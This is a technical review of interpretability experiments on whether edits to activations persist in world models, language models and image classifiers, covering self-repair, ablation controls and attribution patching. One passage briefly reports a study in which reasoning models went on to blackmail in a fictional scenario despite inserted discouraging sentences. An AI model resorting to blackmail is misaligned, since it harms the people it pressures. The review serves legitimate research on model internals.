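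### Training an edit on later frames

The usual LoReFT objective rewards an edit for improving the edited frame, although its value in a rollout depends on the frames that follow. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a version called Delayed LoReFT on the next four frames. With the world model's weights frozen, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \ell\big(\hat o_{t+k},\, o_{t+k}\big),$$

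where $\hat o_{t+k}$ is the predicted frame $k$ steps after the edit, $o_{t+k}$ is the real one, and $\ell$ is the squared error between their pixels. The model still receives only one edit.

The clearest improvement came in DIAMOND on the cart-pole task, where the average gain over eight steps rose from 0.3 to 3.2 points. The gain over steps 17 to 24 also rose, from almost nothing to 1.2, even though training used only four frames. DreamerV3 improved slightly on the same task, from 3.2 to 3.5 over eight steps.

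Elsewhere the results were mixed. Delayed LoReFT beat the usual version in three of nine combinations on the edited frame, five on the next eight frames and six on steps 17 to 24. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training on later frames helps edits last, but five out of nine is barely more than half, and one of the six improvements on steps 17 to 24 only reduced a harm from 1.9 points to 1.6. In DIAMOND on CoinRun, Delayed LoReFT made the edited frame worse by 8.7 points. Its objective starts at $k=1$, so it doesn't penalise damage to the edited frame.

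### A velocity edit over twelve steps

Liu and Chen tested a more demanding kind of edit in their model of two colliding discs. The edit had to send the rollout along a different path, which they compared with a simulator's. The model predicts the discs' motion in a square arena from numeric readings. Each edit changes one disc's velocity along one axis by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. Over the next 12 steps, the largest change shifts a disc that hits nothing by about 0.8, or three times its radius.

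To construct the edit, they gave the model 1,024 pairs of histories that were identical until one disc's velocity changed in one of them. They recorded the difference between the two resulting 192-dimensional states and used a singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions that best summarise these differences. A linear map then predicts how far to move in each direction from the discs' physical state $s$ and the requested change $e$:

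$$z^* = z + U_r c, \qquad c = W s + V e + b.$$

The columns of $U_r$ are the chosen directions, and $c$ contains the distances. The map doesn't require the state that the edit is meant to imitate.

After each edit, the model ran for 12 steps without observations or further changes. Edits using one or two directions failed. Four directions was the smallest number tested that met the criteria in at least two of three trained models. Liu and Chen then applied the procedure unchanged to three newly trained models. In two of them, 87–100% of edits succeeded, whether or not the discs were due to collide. In the third, 97% succeeded when a collision was due but only 71% when none was, which was too few to pass.

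The criterion for replication, set in advance, was success in at least two of the three new models. This is lenient, because a procedure that works in half of all trained models would meet it half the time. The controls are more convincing. Random edits of the same length failed in all three models, and the checks with edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also gave the expected results.

The effect lasted even though the edit quickly left the four directions. In a linear approximation of the model's dynamics, only about 2 to 3% of the edit's strength remained in those directions after one step. This agrees with Chen and Liu's finding that, in the same kind of model, the plane containing the edit moves.

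Liu and Chen's other models help address the concern that training on altered trajectories made the edits last. They trained some models only on ordinary trajectories and gave them an observation in which both components of a disc's velocity had changed. These models carried the change forward in 88% of cases, compared with 96% for models trained on altered velocities, and their errors were larger. Liu and Chen did not try the four-direction edit in these models. But adding the full difference between the two states would reproduce the state that the observation creates, so this edit should last as well as the observed change.

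Liu and Chen edited a disc's position by shifting one coordinate by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The intended edit passed the basic rollout test in all three development models, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. The intended edit also failed the test that compares it with an edit to the wrong disc. The shifts may have been too small for the basic test to detect, since even the largest was less than a disc's radius and would not grow unless the disc hit something. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the edits worked, so it isn't evidence that position edits fade.

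### What distinguishes edits that last

Length alone does not make an edit last. Yao and colleagues' random edits had little effect, though they were as long as useful ones. On CoinRun in DIAMOND, the reference patch helped, but the Delayed LoReFT edit did harm despite being more than twice as long. The size of the first improvement does not reliably predict how long it will last either. The patch's largest immediate gain, on Crafter in DIAMOND, had nearly halved by the eighth frame, while its smallest, on the cart-pole task in DreamerV3, had grown.

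An edit may last longer if it directly changes the part of the state that carries its effect forward. Liu and Chen edited the whole state, and 160 of its 192 dimensions are recurrent memory. The reference patch in DreamerV3 changed only the latent, so it could affect the memory only through the latent. Yao and colleagues suggest editing the components that carry corrections. Patching DreamerV3's memory as well as its latent would be a simple way to try this.

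The environment also affects how long an edit lasts, since without friction an edited disc doesn't slow down until it hits something. The actions that follow an edit can also change how much it helps. In STORM on Crafter, the reference patch gained 4.8 points over eight steps when the player's actions varied more and 2.2 when they varied less, although each figure comes from only about 20 episodes.

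It is less clear whether accuracy makes an edit last longer. The reference patch is accurate, but it also consists of activations that the model computes from real observations, so it may last because the model normally produces such activations. Liu and Chen's edits contradict the original history and still last, which suggests that edits need not be accurate to last, but their model is much simpler than the other three. A better test would patch the same model with activations from the correct CoinRun level and from a different one, then compare how long each terrain lasts.

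## Recovery while a language model writes

A language model runs one pass for every token it writes, so an edit made in one pass can lose its effect in later ones. A transformer's state consists of the text so far and a cache of activations computed from that text, rather than a compact memory like the RSSM's.

For each token, every attention head computes a key, which determines how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value, which is the information they copy from it. The model stores both. Let $y_t$ be the token at position $t$, $c_t$ everything stored for it, and $C_{t-1}$ the cache for all earlier positions. Then

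$$c_t = g(C_{t-1},\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C_{t-1},\, y_t).$$

An edit at position $t$ can change the next token and, in the layers after the edited one, $c_t$. It cannot change $C_{t-1}$, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The next pass starts from the new token's embedding, so the edit can affect later passes only through the cache and the text. Later tokens can still copy whatever the edit overwrote from the unchanged earlier context. Unlike self-repair, this recovery can occur even if the edit had its full effect on the next token.

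### Two ways to carry an edit forward

In an unedited run, the cache holds no information beyond the text, because the model could recompute the cache from the text. After an edit, the cache no longer matches what an unedited model would compute from the same text. To isolate the text's effect, a researcher can give the text from an edited run to an unedited copy of the model, which builds a clean cache from it. Any remaining difference from a fully unedited run comes from the text. This works like the third run in the cart example, which separated the error in the agent's estimate from the cart's real displacement.

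A change to the cache alone can influence later text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes the stored keys and values at one position a single time, after the model has processed the prompt. The effect of such an edit on later tokens depends on how much attention each head gives the edited position. A head that attends mainly to that position passes on most of a change to its value, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions passes on 1%, which falls to 0.5% once the text has grown to 200 positions.

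Generated text can also carry an edit's effect forward, which works against recovery. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of a prompt, or a few tokens starting there. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse the request without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, these brief edits often kept much of the effect of steering every token. They also influenced how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu say they cannot tell from their experiments whether altered internal states or the generated text carried the effect.

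In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and picked one chain of reasoning per question that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave growing portions of that reasoning to the same model without the hint. The more of it the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The model had never processed the hint in these runs, so the hint's influence came only through the text.

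In the same study, when Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, similar content often reappeared later. They also inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage a model from blackmail in a fictional scenario. These shifted the plan in the surrounding text 65% of the time, compared with 67% for sentences sampled from the model itself. But the handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail, while the sampled ones had much larger effects. Macar and colleagues report that models often ignored or quickly overwrote inserted sentences that didn't fit.

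Reasoning text is redundant enough to make such recovery plausible. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took mathematical reasoning and first cut everything after the point where the model could answer. They then removed as many of the remaining steps as they could while keeping at least four out of five sampled answers correct. With their best method, an average of 18 to 31% of the steps was enough, depending on the model and dataset. A mistake in one of the other steps might therefore do little harm, although deleting a step is a milder change than replacing it with a false one.

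### Restarts under constant steering

Models sometimes return to a question they were asked even while an edit continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took their steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, has its own direction and often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

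McKenzie and colleagues boosted one latent on every generated token. They set the strength so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 points out of 100, since weaker steering had little effect and stronger steering produced gibberish. Another language model graded the responses and counted a new attempt only if the response explicitly started over, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right".

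In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while a latent for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 for the first attempt to 75 for the second, which still contained an out-of-place reference to Snell's law, from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its score in 3.8%. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their scores in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training, and it covers only explicit restarts. A model might recover without saying so, or in words that the grader misses. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) mentions a case in which banning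 words of doubt led a model to check its work in Chinese. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader grader for gradual recovery but dropped it because it gave an average of 8.2 out of 10 to responses that a person rated 3.3.

Some of the model's internal features, or latents, contribute to the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with the right question and with the wrong one, and found 26 latents that distinguished the two. When they set these latents to zero, the share of responses with several attempts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share of responses that improved fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random latents with similar activity to zero did not reduce either share.

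About half of the 26 latents were equally or less active on mismatched answers, so the set does not consist only of detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, ablating either the latents that were more active on mismatches or the remaining ones reduced successful restarts. That test had only about 240 responses per condition, so the 5.0% success rate without ablation represents about 12 restarts. Later layers may also compensate for the ablation, in which case a drop of a quarter would understate how much these latents contribute in the intact model.

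### What the two controls explain

The model might restart because it detects the steering internally, or because the text it has already written is off-topic. To test the second possibility, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered response and let it continue. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% for the steered model.

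Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The steered model may restart for a different reason, but an internal detector of steering isn't needed to explain its restarts. The lower success rate under steering suggests that the edit continues to damage the new attempt. However, the unsteered copy also had a clean cache, so the control doesn't show how much of the damage came from the continuing edit and how much from earlier edited activations still in the cache.

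The other control asks why the answer stays on topic after a restart. On-topic text might keep the model on topic by itself, whether or not the model has corrected itself. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 successful restarts and compared what the model wrote under steering in three conditions:

| Text before the scored part | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering, as long as the model's text after its restart | 30.4 |
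| The model's own response, including its restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounted for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be better context than ordinary on-topic text because it names the mistake. Self-correction may also activate internal mechanisms such as the 26 latents, or the model may use the steering as a clue to what it should suppress.

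Selection could also explain part of the gap. The 447 cases were all restarts that improved the score, while the second row includes continuations whether or not they succeeded. A fairer comparison would restart the steered model many times from the same "wait, that's not right" and score every continuation.

McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. They did not steer the model during training, and doing so might have taught it to recover more successfully.

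### An edit that the model carries forward

A single edit can persist even when all the text contradicts it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*) trained language models on a task with an exact rule. The model receives a list of moves and writes the state after each one. A state has a visible coordinate, one of four cells on a grid, and a hidden bit. The cell depends only on which moves have occurred, while the bit also depends on their order. Despite its name, the hidden bit appears in the text as a token the model writes.

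They edited the activation at this token to represent the opposite bit and left the printed token unchanged. Suppose the bit is 1 and the edit makes it 0. A model that computes from the edited state should write 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if the move leaves it alone. An edit that merely pushed the output towards 1 would produce 1 in both cases.

Shih and colleagues used two versions of the task, based on the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$, which differ in how moves change the bit. The next bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the prediction usually changed to match. When they copied in an activation from another run in which a different bit had come next, the prediction matched the current move in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 90% for $D_8$, so the edit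 had not simply copied the other run's answer. A second model, Mistral-7B, also passed these tests after the same training as the first, but models trained only on final answers did not.

The model could have recovered the original bit from the moves and the printed token, which were unedited, but it used the cached activation instead. In the $Q_8$ version, blocking only the attention connection from the edited token to the position that predicts the next bit removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state.

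The change also lasted when the model wrote the whole sequence itself. Shih and colleagues kept only sequences that were correct up to the edit, which excluded more than half of those for $Q_8$. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of $Q_8$ cases and 85% of $D_8$ cases. After the first step, the printed text could also preserve the change, because the model had written a new state based on the edited one.

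Steering may produce the right answer without such a change of state. Shih and colleagues tested Function Vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. On the $Q_8$ task, a vector built in a similar way produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, but only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that the successful state edit used. Later layers might still convert the vector into the same state, so this comparison alone doesn't show what the vector does.

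Shih and colleagues looked further at two word tasks, English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B and changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled. Copying the last token's activation from a correctly ordered prompt into one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it into that layer and every later one. Adding the Function Vectors had 82% of that effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but the vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural change. When the researchers subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, its task-specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network, so there was no sign that the model had quickly turned it into a lasting state.

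The one-layer copy may fail because later layers, which still attend to the shuffled examples, overwrite the copied activation, or because the last token does not yet contain enough information about the task at that layer. Blocking the last token's attention to the examples after the copy would help distinguish these explanations, since the copy should then work better if the examples were causing the overwriting.

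### The comparison with filtering

The unedited prompt can contradict an edited state, as a camera image can in a world model. The effect depends on how much the model relies on the prompt rather than on its latest state. Shih and colleagues' model behaves like a filter with a gain near zero, probably because its training rewarded computing each state from the one before. Constant steering resembles the controller that adds 1 at every step. Observations can limit the resulting error but not remove it, much as Llama's corrected answer still mentioned Snell's law.

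But a filter corrects part of its error at every step, while Llama usually doesn't restart, and changes abruptly when it does. A transformer can also return to the original question hundreds of tokens later, whereas a filter keeps no old measurements.

The biggest difference is that a language model writes most of the text it later conditions on, whereas a camera image comes from the environment. If an edit changes that text, the model may treat its own mistake as evidence, as the hint experiment shows. User messages and tool results are closer to real observations. In the state-tracking task, a researcher could add a message with the correct bit after the edit and measure how often the model returns to the original state.

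## What a vanished effect shows about causal role

When an edit changes nothing, it is tempting to conclude that the network doesn't use the edited part. The argument runs:

1. If the network used X, changing X would change the output.
2. A researcher changed X, and the output stayed the same.
3. So the network does not use X.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is often false. The network may use X and compensate for its loss, as GPT-2 small does when it loses its name movers. It may use X and then overwrite the edit, so a researcher who checks only the final output misses an earlier effect. It may have finished using X before the edit, as probably happened in the vision transformer, which had already collected its count in the summary vector. Or the rest of the network may be unable to read the new value. For example, if an edit shifts the probabilities of an RSSM's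 latent but the model still samples the same category, everything downstream receives the same input.

McGrath and colleagues warn against this inference and add that more important components are more likely to survive ablation. If so, the inference fails most often for the components researchers most want to find.

The edit may also have an effect that the chosen measurement misses. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses an earlier study that traced Pythia-70M's ability to continue a numbered list to a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item. Nothing seemed to influence that feature, because the study had measured only effects on the final prediction. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found earlier features that detect, in turn, particular numbers, lists of numbers, and increasing sequences. This is a single case, but it shows that a component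 can affect a later one without visibly changing the output.

### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose that a network outputs 1 if component A or component B is active, and that both are active.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Philosophers call it overdetermination when removing either of two components alone has no effect but removing both has a large one. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the standard usage covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

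Networks compute with continuous values, but saturation can produce nearly the same result. For example, if the output is $1/(1+e^{4-8(a+b)})$, it is 0.99999 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, 0.982 when only one is, and 0.018 when both are 0. Removing one component lowers the output by less than 0.02, and removing both lowers it by 0.98.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect. The softmax redistribution that Edin and colleagues later measured comes close, since removing two attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of removing each separately.

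A backup produces the same table. The invented network that illustrated backups earlier, $y = p + b(1-p)$, can also be written $p + b - pb$, which is 1 whenever $p$ or $b$ is 1. In the overdetermined network both components send their signal, whereas in the network with a backup only $p$ does, and the backup's output $b(1-p)$ stays at zero until $p$ fails. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. Removing the components in every combination cannot distinguish the two networks, so a researcher has to record what each component writes in the intact network or hold one of those outputs fixed.

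### Actual causality

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality concerns what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. McGrath and colleagues suggest using it to decide whether an ablated layer or the layers that compensate for it are responsible for an output. In the version in Halpern's 2016 book, A caused an outcome if both occurred and changing A would have changed the outcome while some set of other variables kept their actual values. If the outcome would have changed only when several variables changed together, the smallest such group is the cause and each variable in it is part of the cause.

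In the network with a backup, if the backup's output is held at zero, its value in the intact network, removing $p$ lowers the network's output from 1 to 0, so $p$ is a cause. Removing $b$ never changes the network's output while $p$ is active, so $b$ is not a cause. In the overdetermined network, the output stays at 1 when A is removed and B is held at 1. Neither component is a cause by itself, but the two together are. An earlier version of the definition allowed B to be held at 0, within limits, and counted each component as a cause.

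The theory thus counts the primary component as the cause in a clean case of preemption, but real networks are less clean. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name movers and froze the backups, the margin fell by about a third, so the right name still scored higher on average. By this test, the name movers caused part of the margin but did not cause the right name to score higher. That conclusion might change if more components were frozen, and it also depends on which components the researcher treats as variables.

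Erasure is a difficult case for the theory. If $x$ writes $u$ and a later layer cancels it by writing $-u$, the output is zero with or without $x$. But if the later layer's contribution is held at $-u$, removing $x$ changes the output to $-u$. Under the theory, $x$ therefore counts as a cause of the zero output, which is hardly what researchers mean when they ask whether the network uses $x$.

It helps to replace that question with more specific ones. In a pair of components, one is necessary if removing it alone changes the output, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the output back after both are removed. How much it contributes in the intact network is a third question. The table applies four tests to a pair of components with yes-or-no signals.

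| Role of the component | Remove it alone | Remove both, restore only this one | Its signal in the intact network | Remove it while the other's output is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two causes, either enough | no change | output returns | present | no change |
| Primary with a backup | no change | output returns | present | output lost |
| Dormant backup | no change | output returns | absent | no change |
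| One of two causes, both needed | output lost | output stays lost | present | output lost |
| Unused | no change | output stays lost | present or absent | no change |

Removing a component alone gives the same result for four of these five roles. Restoring it distinguishes an unused component from components in the other three roles. Mueller therefore recommends both ablating components where they are active and activating them where they are inactive.

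### Crediting a part with too much

Restoring a component can cause the opposite mistake of overstating its normal role, because a dormant backup passes that test even though it does nothing in normal use. Measuring a component only after damaging the network has the same problem. In GPT-2 small, measuring the backup heads only after removing the name movers would overstate the backup heads' normal contribution about threefold.

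An edit can also do damage that has little to do with what the edited part computes, because some places in a network are sensitive to any disturbance. Tahmina Kousar and Tehseen Zia tested for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence through a recurrent state. The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has six of each.

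They first replaced one block's output with its average, which changes the output by some vector $\Delta$. As a control, they added $\Delta$ with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector had the same size and entered at the same place, but no longer matched what the block had computed. They used ten shuffles per block and all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

The real ablations lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the controls did almost the same damage. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the controls were 0.016 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.044 points worse to 0.016 points better. The block whose ablation lowered accuracy most, by 1.13 points, lost about 1.3 points under the control. Kousar and Zia conclude that this block ranks first because its position is fragile, although in an ordinary ablation study it would have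 been considered the most important block in the model.

The method does detect content in other models. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, ablating a layer did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control. But ablating a layer also did more damage overall in DeiT-Small, 2.10 points on average against 0.34 in MambaVision-T, so the raw comparison is a little unfair. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical size of the content effects by the typical damage. This ratio was 0.91 for DeiT-Small but 0.24 for Swin-T, another attention-only model, so MambaVision-T's ratio of 0.20 is not unusual.

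Blocks that seemed unimportant when ablated individually mattered a great deal as a group. Ablating the six attention blocks one at a time lowered performance by a total of 2.96 points, but ablating them all at once lowered it by 20.6. Shuffled controls for the whole group lowered it by 7.8 points, even when they preserved the alignment between the disturbances in different blocks. The six Mamba blocks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with drops of 3.9 points for the real ablation and 1.8 for the control. Pairs of blocks mostly did not show this pattern. Of the four pairs that interacted most strongly, only one did clearly more harm than its aligned control.

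Shuffled controls can themselves be unnatural. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the control reduced performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling moves large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia repeated the MambaVision-T test with a control that only flips signs and reached the same conclusion. Neither control shows whether attention blocks are more fragile themselves or are just in more fragile positions, because they come last in each stage of the model.

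### What each design can establish

The designs below test different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

| Design | What it tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing later components | What the edit does if nothing responds | Combines activations that may never occur together |
| Joint ablation | Whether several parts can replace one another | The number of combinations grows very fast |
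| Graded doses | Whether the response is gradual or has a threshold | Several runs per part, and paired inputs to set the scale |
| Size-matched controls | Whether damage depends on content or only on size and place | About ten extra runs per edit |
| Gradient-based attribution | Which of very many parts are likely to matter | Estimates need checking with real edits |
| Editing at every step | What happens while the edited value lasts | Prevents the model from updating that value |
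| Editing $h$ and $z$ together | Whether one half of the state was masking an edit to the other | Needs a pair of values that belong together |
| Withholding observations | Whether observations or the model's dynamics removed the edit | Predictions drift, so the unedited run must go without observations too |
| Paired rollouts with shared noise | How much of a difference comes from the edit and not from chance | The pairing weakens once the runs take different actions |

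Freezing takes only two runs, one to record the activations and another to apply the edit. But researchers can't use it to distinguish repair from erasure without a record of what the later components wrote in the intact run.

Joint ablation of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would require testing 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this work by starting from a known primary set. With the three name movers removed, the other 141 heads need about two evaluations each. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the eight documented backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone. But in a case of true overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from, because removing any single component has no effect.

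*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that patches many random subsets of components and compares the average effect of those that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. The paper notes that interactions between components bias this estimate. This bias is useful for finding overdetermined components. If each subset includes each component with probability $p$, patching A in the A-or-B network changes the output only when the subset also contains B, so A receives a score of $p$ instead of zero. A larger $p$ makes such pairs easier to find but also disturbs more of the network.

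Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the edit, which shows how the response changes with dose, but the slope alone doesn't distinguish a backup that compensates by degrees from a mechanism that removes the edit.

### Attribution when effects cancel

Testing every part separately is often impractical. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one takes its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

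$$\hat I(n) = \big(n_{\text{noise}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n_{\text{clean}}$ and $n_{\text{noise}}$ are the activation's values on the original and the replacement prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the behaviour. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation.

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for attribution patching to miss an important component. One occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. The softmax is then so flat that the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch would move the attention elsewhere. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.

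The other problem is that when compensation nearly cancels an effect, a small error in estimating one part can badly distort the total. Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

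AtP* handles this with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward run once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the results:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big| .$$

Suppose the network in the example has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The combined score is $1.08/9 = 0.12$. If the two effects had cancelled completely, the score would still have been about 0.11, although the true total would be zero. GradDrop can therefore detect a component whose effect has vanished, but it needs one backward run per layer.

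In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly. Two had direct effects more than 5 and 12 times their total effects, as the cancellation explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so the effects that cancelled must have been indirect. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because exact cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

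AtP* still aims to estimate the total effect, which compensation lowers. It speeds up the search for parts that matter when patched alone but is poor at finding backups. Gong and colleagues found that AtP* with GradDrop was the best gradient-based score in the intact model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.665. When they instead used the difference between that score with and without the name movers, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.938, almost level with conditional co-ablation. The later GIM method of Edin and colleagues corrects gradients for softmax redistribution but, like ordinary AtP*, uses only the intact model.

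### Holding an edit in place

A researcher can edit a world model's state once, then let the model run as usual, to test the effect of the state having a certain value at one moment. Repeating the edit at every step instead tests the effect of keeping that value fixed, whatever the model predicts or observes. The two results can differ greatly even in a simple linear model.

Take the RSSM example with $F_h = 0.9$ and $F_z = 0.1$, where the memory keeps nine-tenths of any change and takes in a tenth of the latent's. With the good sensor, a single edit of 1 to the latent changes the memory by 0.1 after one step and by 0.056 after ten. If the edit is held, the change in the memory after $k$ steps is

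$$\delta h_k = 1 - 0.9^k ,$$

which is 0.65 after ten steps. The held edit has nearly twelve times the effect of the single one, and the gap keeps growing.

In an RSSM, camera images reach the memory only through the latent $z$, so holding all of $z$ fixed also stops new images from reaching the memory. A change in the agent's behaviour might then come from the edited fact or from the missing images. It is safer to hold only the part of $z$ that encodes the fact, if the researcher can isolate it, and to compare the result with a run that holds the same part at its original value.

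If a held edit changes the behaviour and a single edit doesn't, the policy responds to the value but the model does not maintain the edited value. A held edit to $z$ that leaves the behaviour unchanged is weaker evidence that the policy does not use the fact, because the policy may read the same fact from $h$.

Editing $h$ and $z$ together removes that uncertainty because the policy has no other inputs. In Mueller's terms, the pair is a bottleneck, meaning every causal path passes through it. Neurons and attention heads are rarely bottlenecks, so their effects on one another often don't reach the output.

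### A hypothetical case: the locked door

In a hypothetical case, a Dreamer agent reaches a fork. The short corridor leads through a door, and the long one goes around it. Earlier, the agent passed a green lamp, which meant the door was unlocked. At the fork, a researcher edits the latent $z_t$ until a probe classifies the door as locked. The agent still takes the short corridor.

The researcher should first run two episodes without any edit, changing only the colour of the lamp. If the policy chooses the short corridor with probability 0.95 after a green lamp and 0.05 after a red one, the lock affects its choice. If the probability is 0.95 in both episodes, the agent tries the door regardless, and even a perfect edit would not change its choice.

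These probabilities are also a better measure than the agent's choice. The edit might have lowered the probability of choosing the short corridor from 0.95 to 0.60 and still left it the most likely choice. With shared random draws, the choice changes only if the probability falls below the number drawn, so a single pair of runs could easily show no change.

Next, instead of using the probe-based edit, the researcher copies values recorded at the same fork in the red-lamp episode into the green-lamp episode. Copying both $h$ and $z$ must give 0.05, because the policy then receives exactly what it received in the red-lamp episode. The informative runs copy only $h$ or only $z$.

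| Copy only $z$ | Copy only $h$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | The policy reads the lock from $z$, and the first edit failed to change it properly |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | The policy reads the lock from $h$, which the first edit left alone |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | An "unlocked" signal in either is enough, as in the A-or-B network |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | A "locked" signal in either is enough to turn the agent away |

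Intermediate values would suggest that both contribute. Because $h$ and $z$ normally agree about the lock, the mixed states are unusual, and the researcher also needs a control. One option is to copy $z$ from another green-lamp episode that differs in something irrelevant, chosen so that the copy changes about as many of the latent's variables as the original edit did. If that also turns the agent away, the effect has little to do with the lock.

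If the researcher had made the edit five steps before the fork, it might have worked at first but faded before the agent reached the fork. Four runs can test this. The researcher makes the edit once or repeats it at every step, and tries each version with and without camera images. To withhold the images, the researcher samples the latent from the prior. Dreamer's policy was trained on imagined sequences, which use latents of this kind, but each run still needs an unedited control under the same conditions.

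If a single edit redirects the agent only when it gets no images, new observations were correcting the edit, perhaps because the lamp was still in view. If a single edit fails both with and without images but a held edit succeeds, the model's own dynamics were erasing the single edit. If the held edit also fails, the most likely explanation is that $h$ still carries the original fact, which the researcher can check by copying $h$ at the fork.

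The agent may also have used the lamp before the edit. It might have turned towards the short corridor as soon as it passed the green lamp, after which its heading determined the route. Moving the edit back one step at a time would test this. If the explanation is right, edits made just after the agent passes the lamp would redirect it, and later ones would not.

Even if every edit failed and the two unedited episodes had looked the same, the researcher could conclude only that the lock doesn't affect this choice at this fork. The agent may lose very little by trying a locked door here. Retraining the agent with a shorter detour, or with a penalty for trying a locked door, would show whether its choice can come to depend on the lock.
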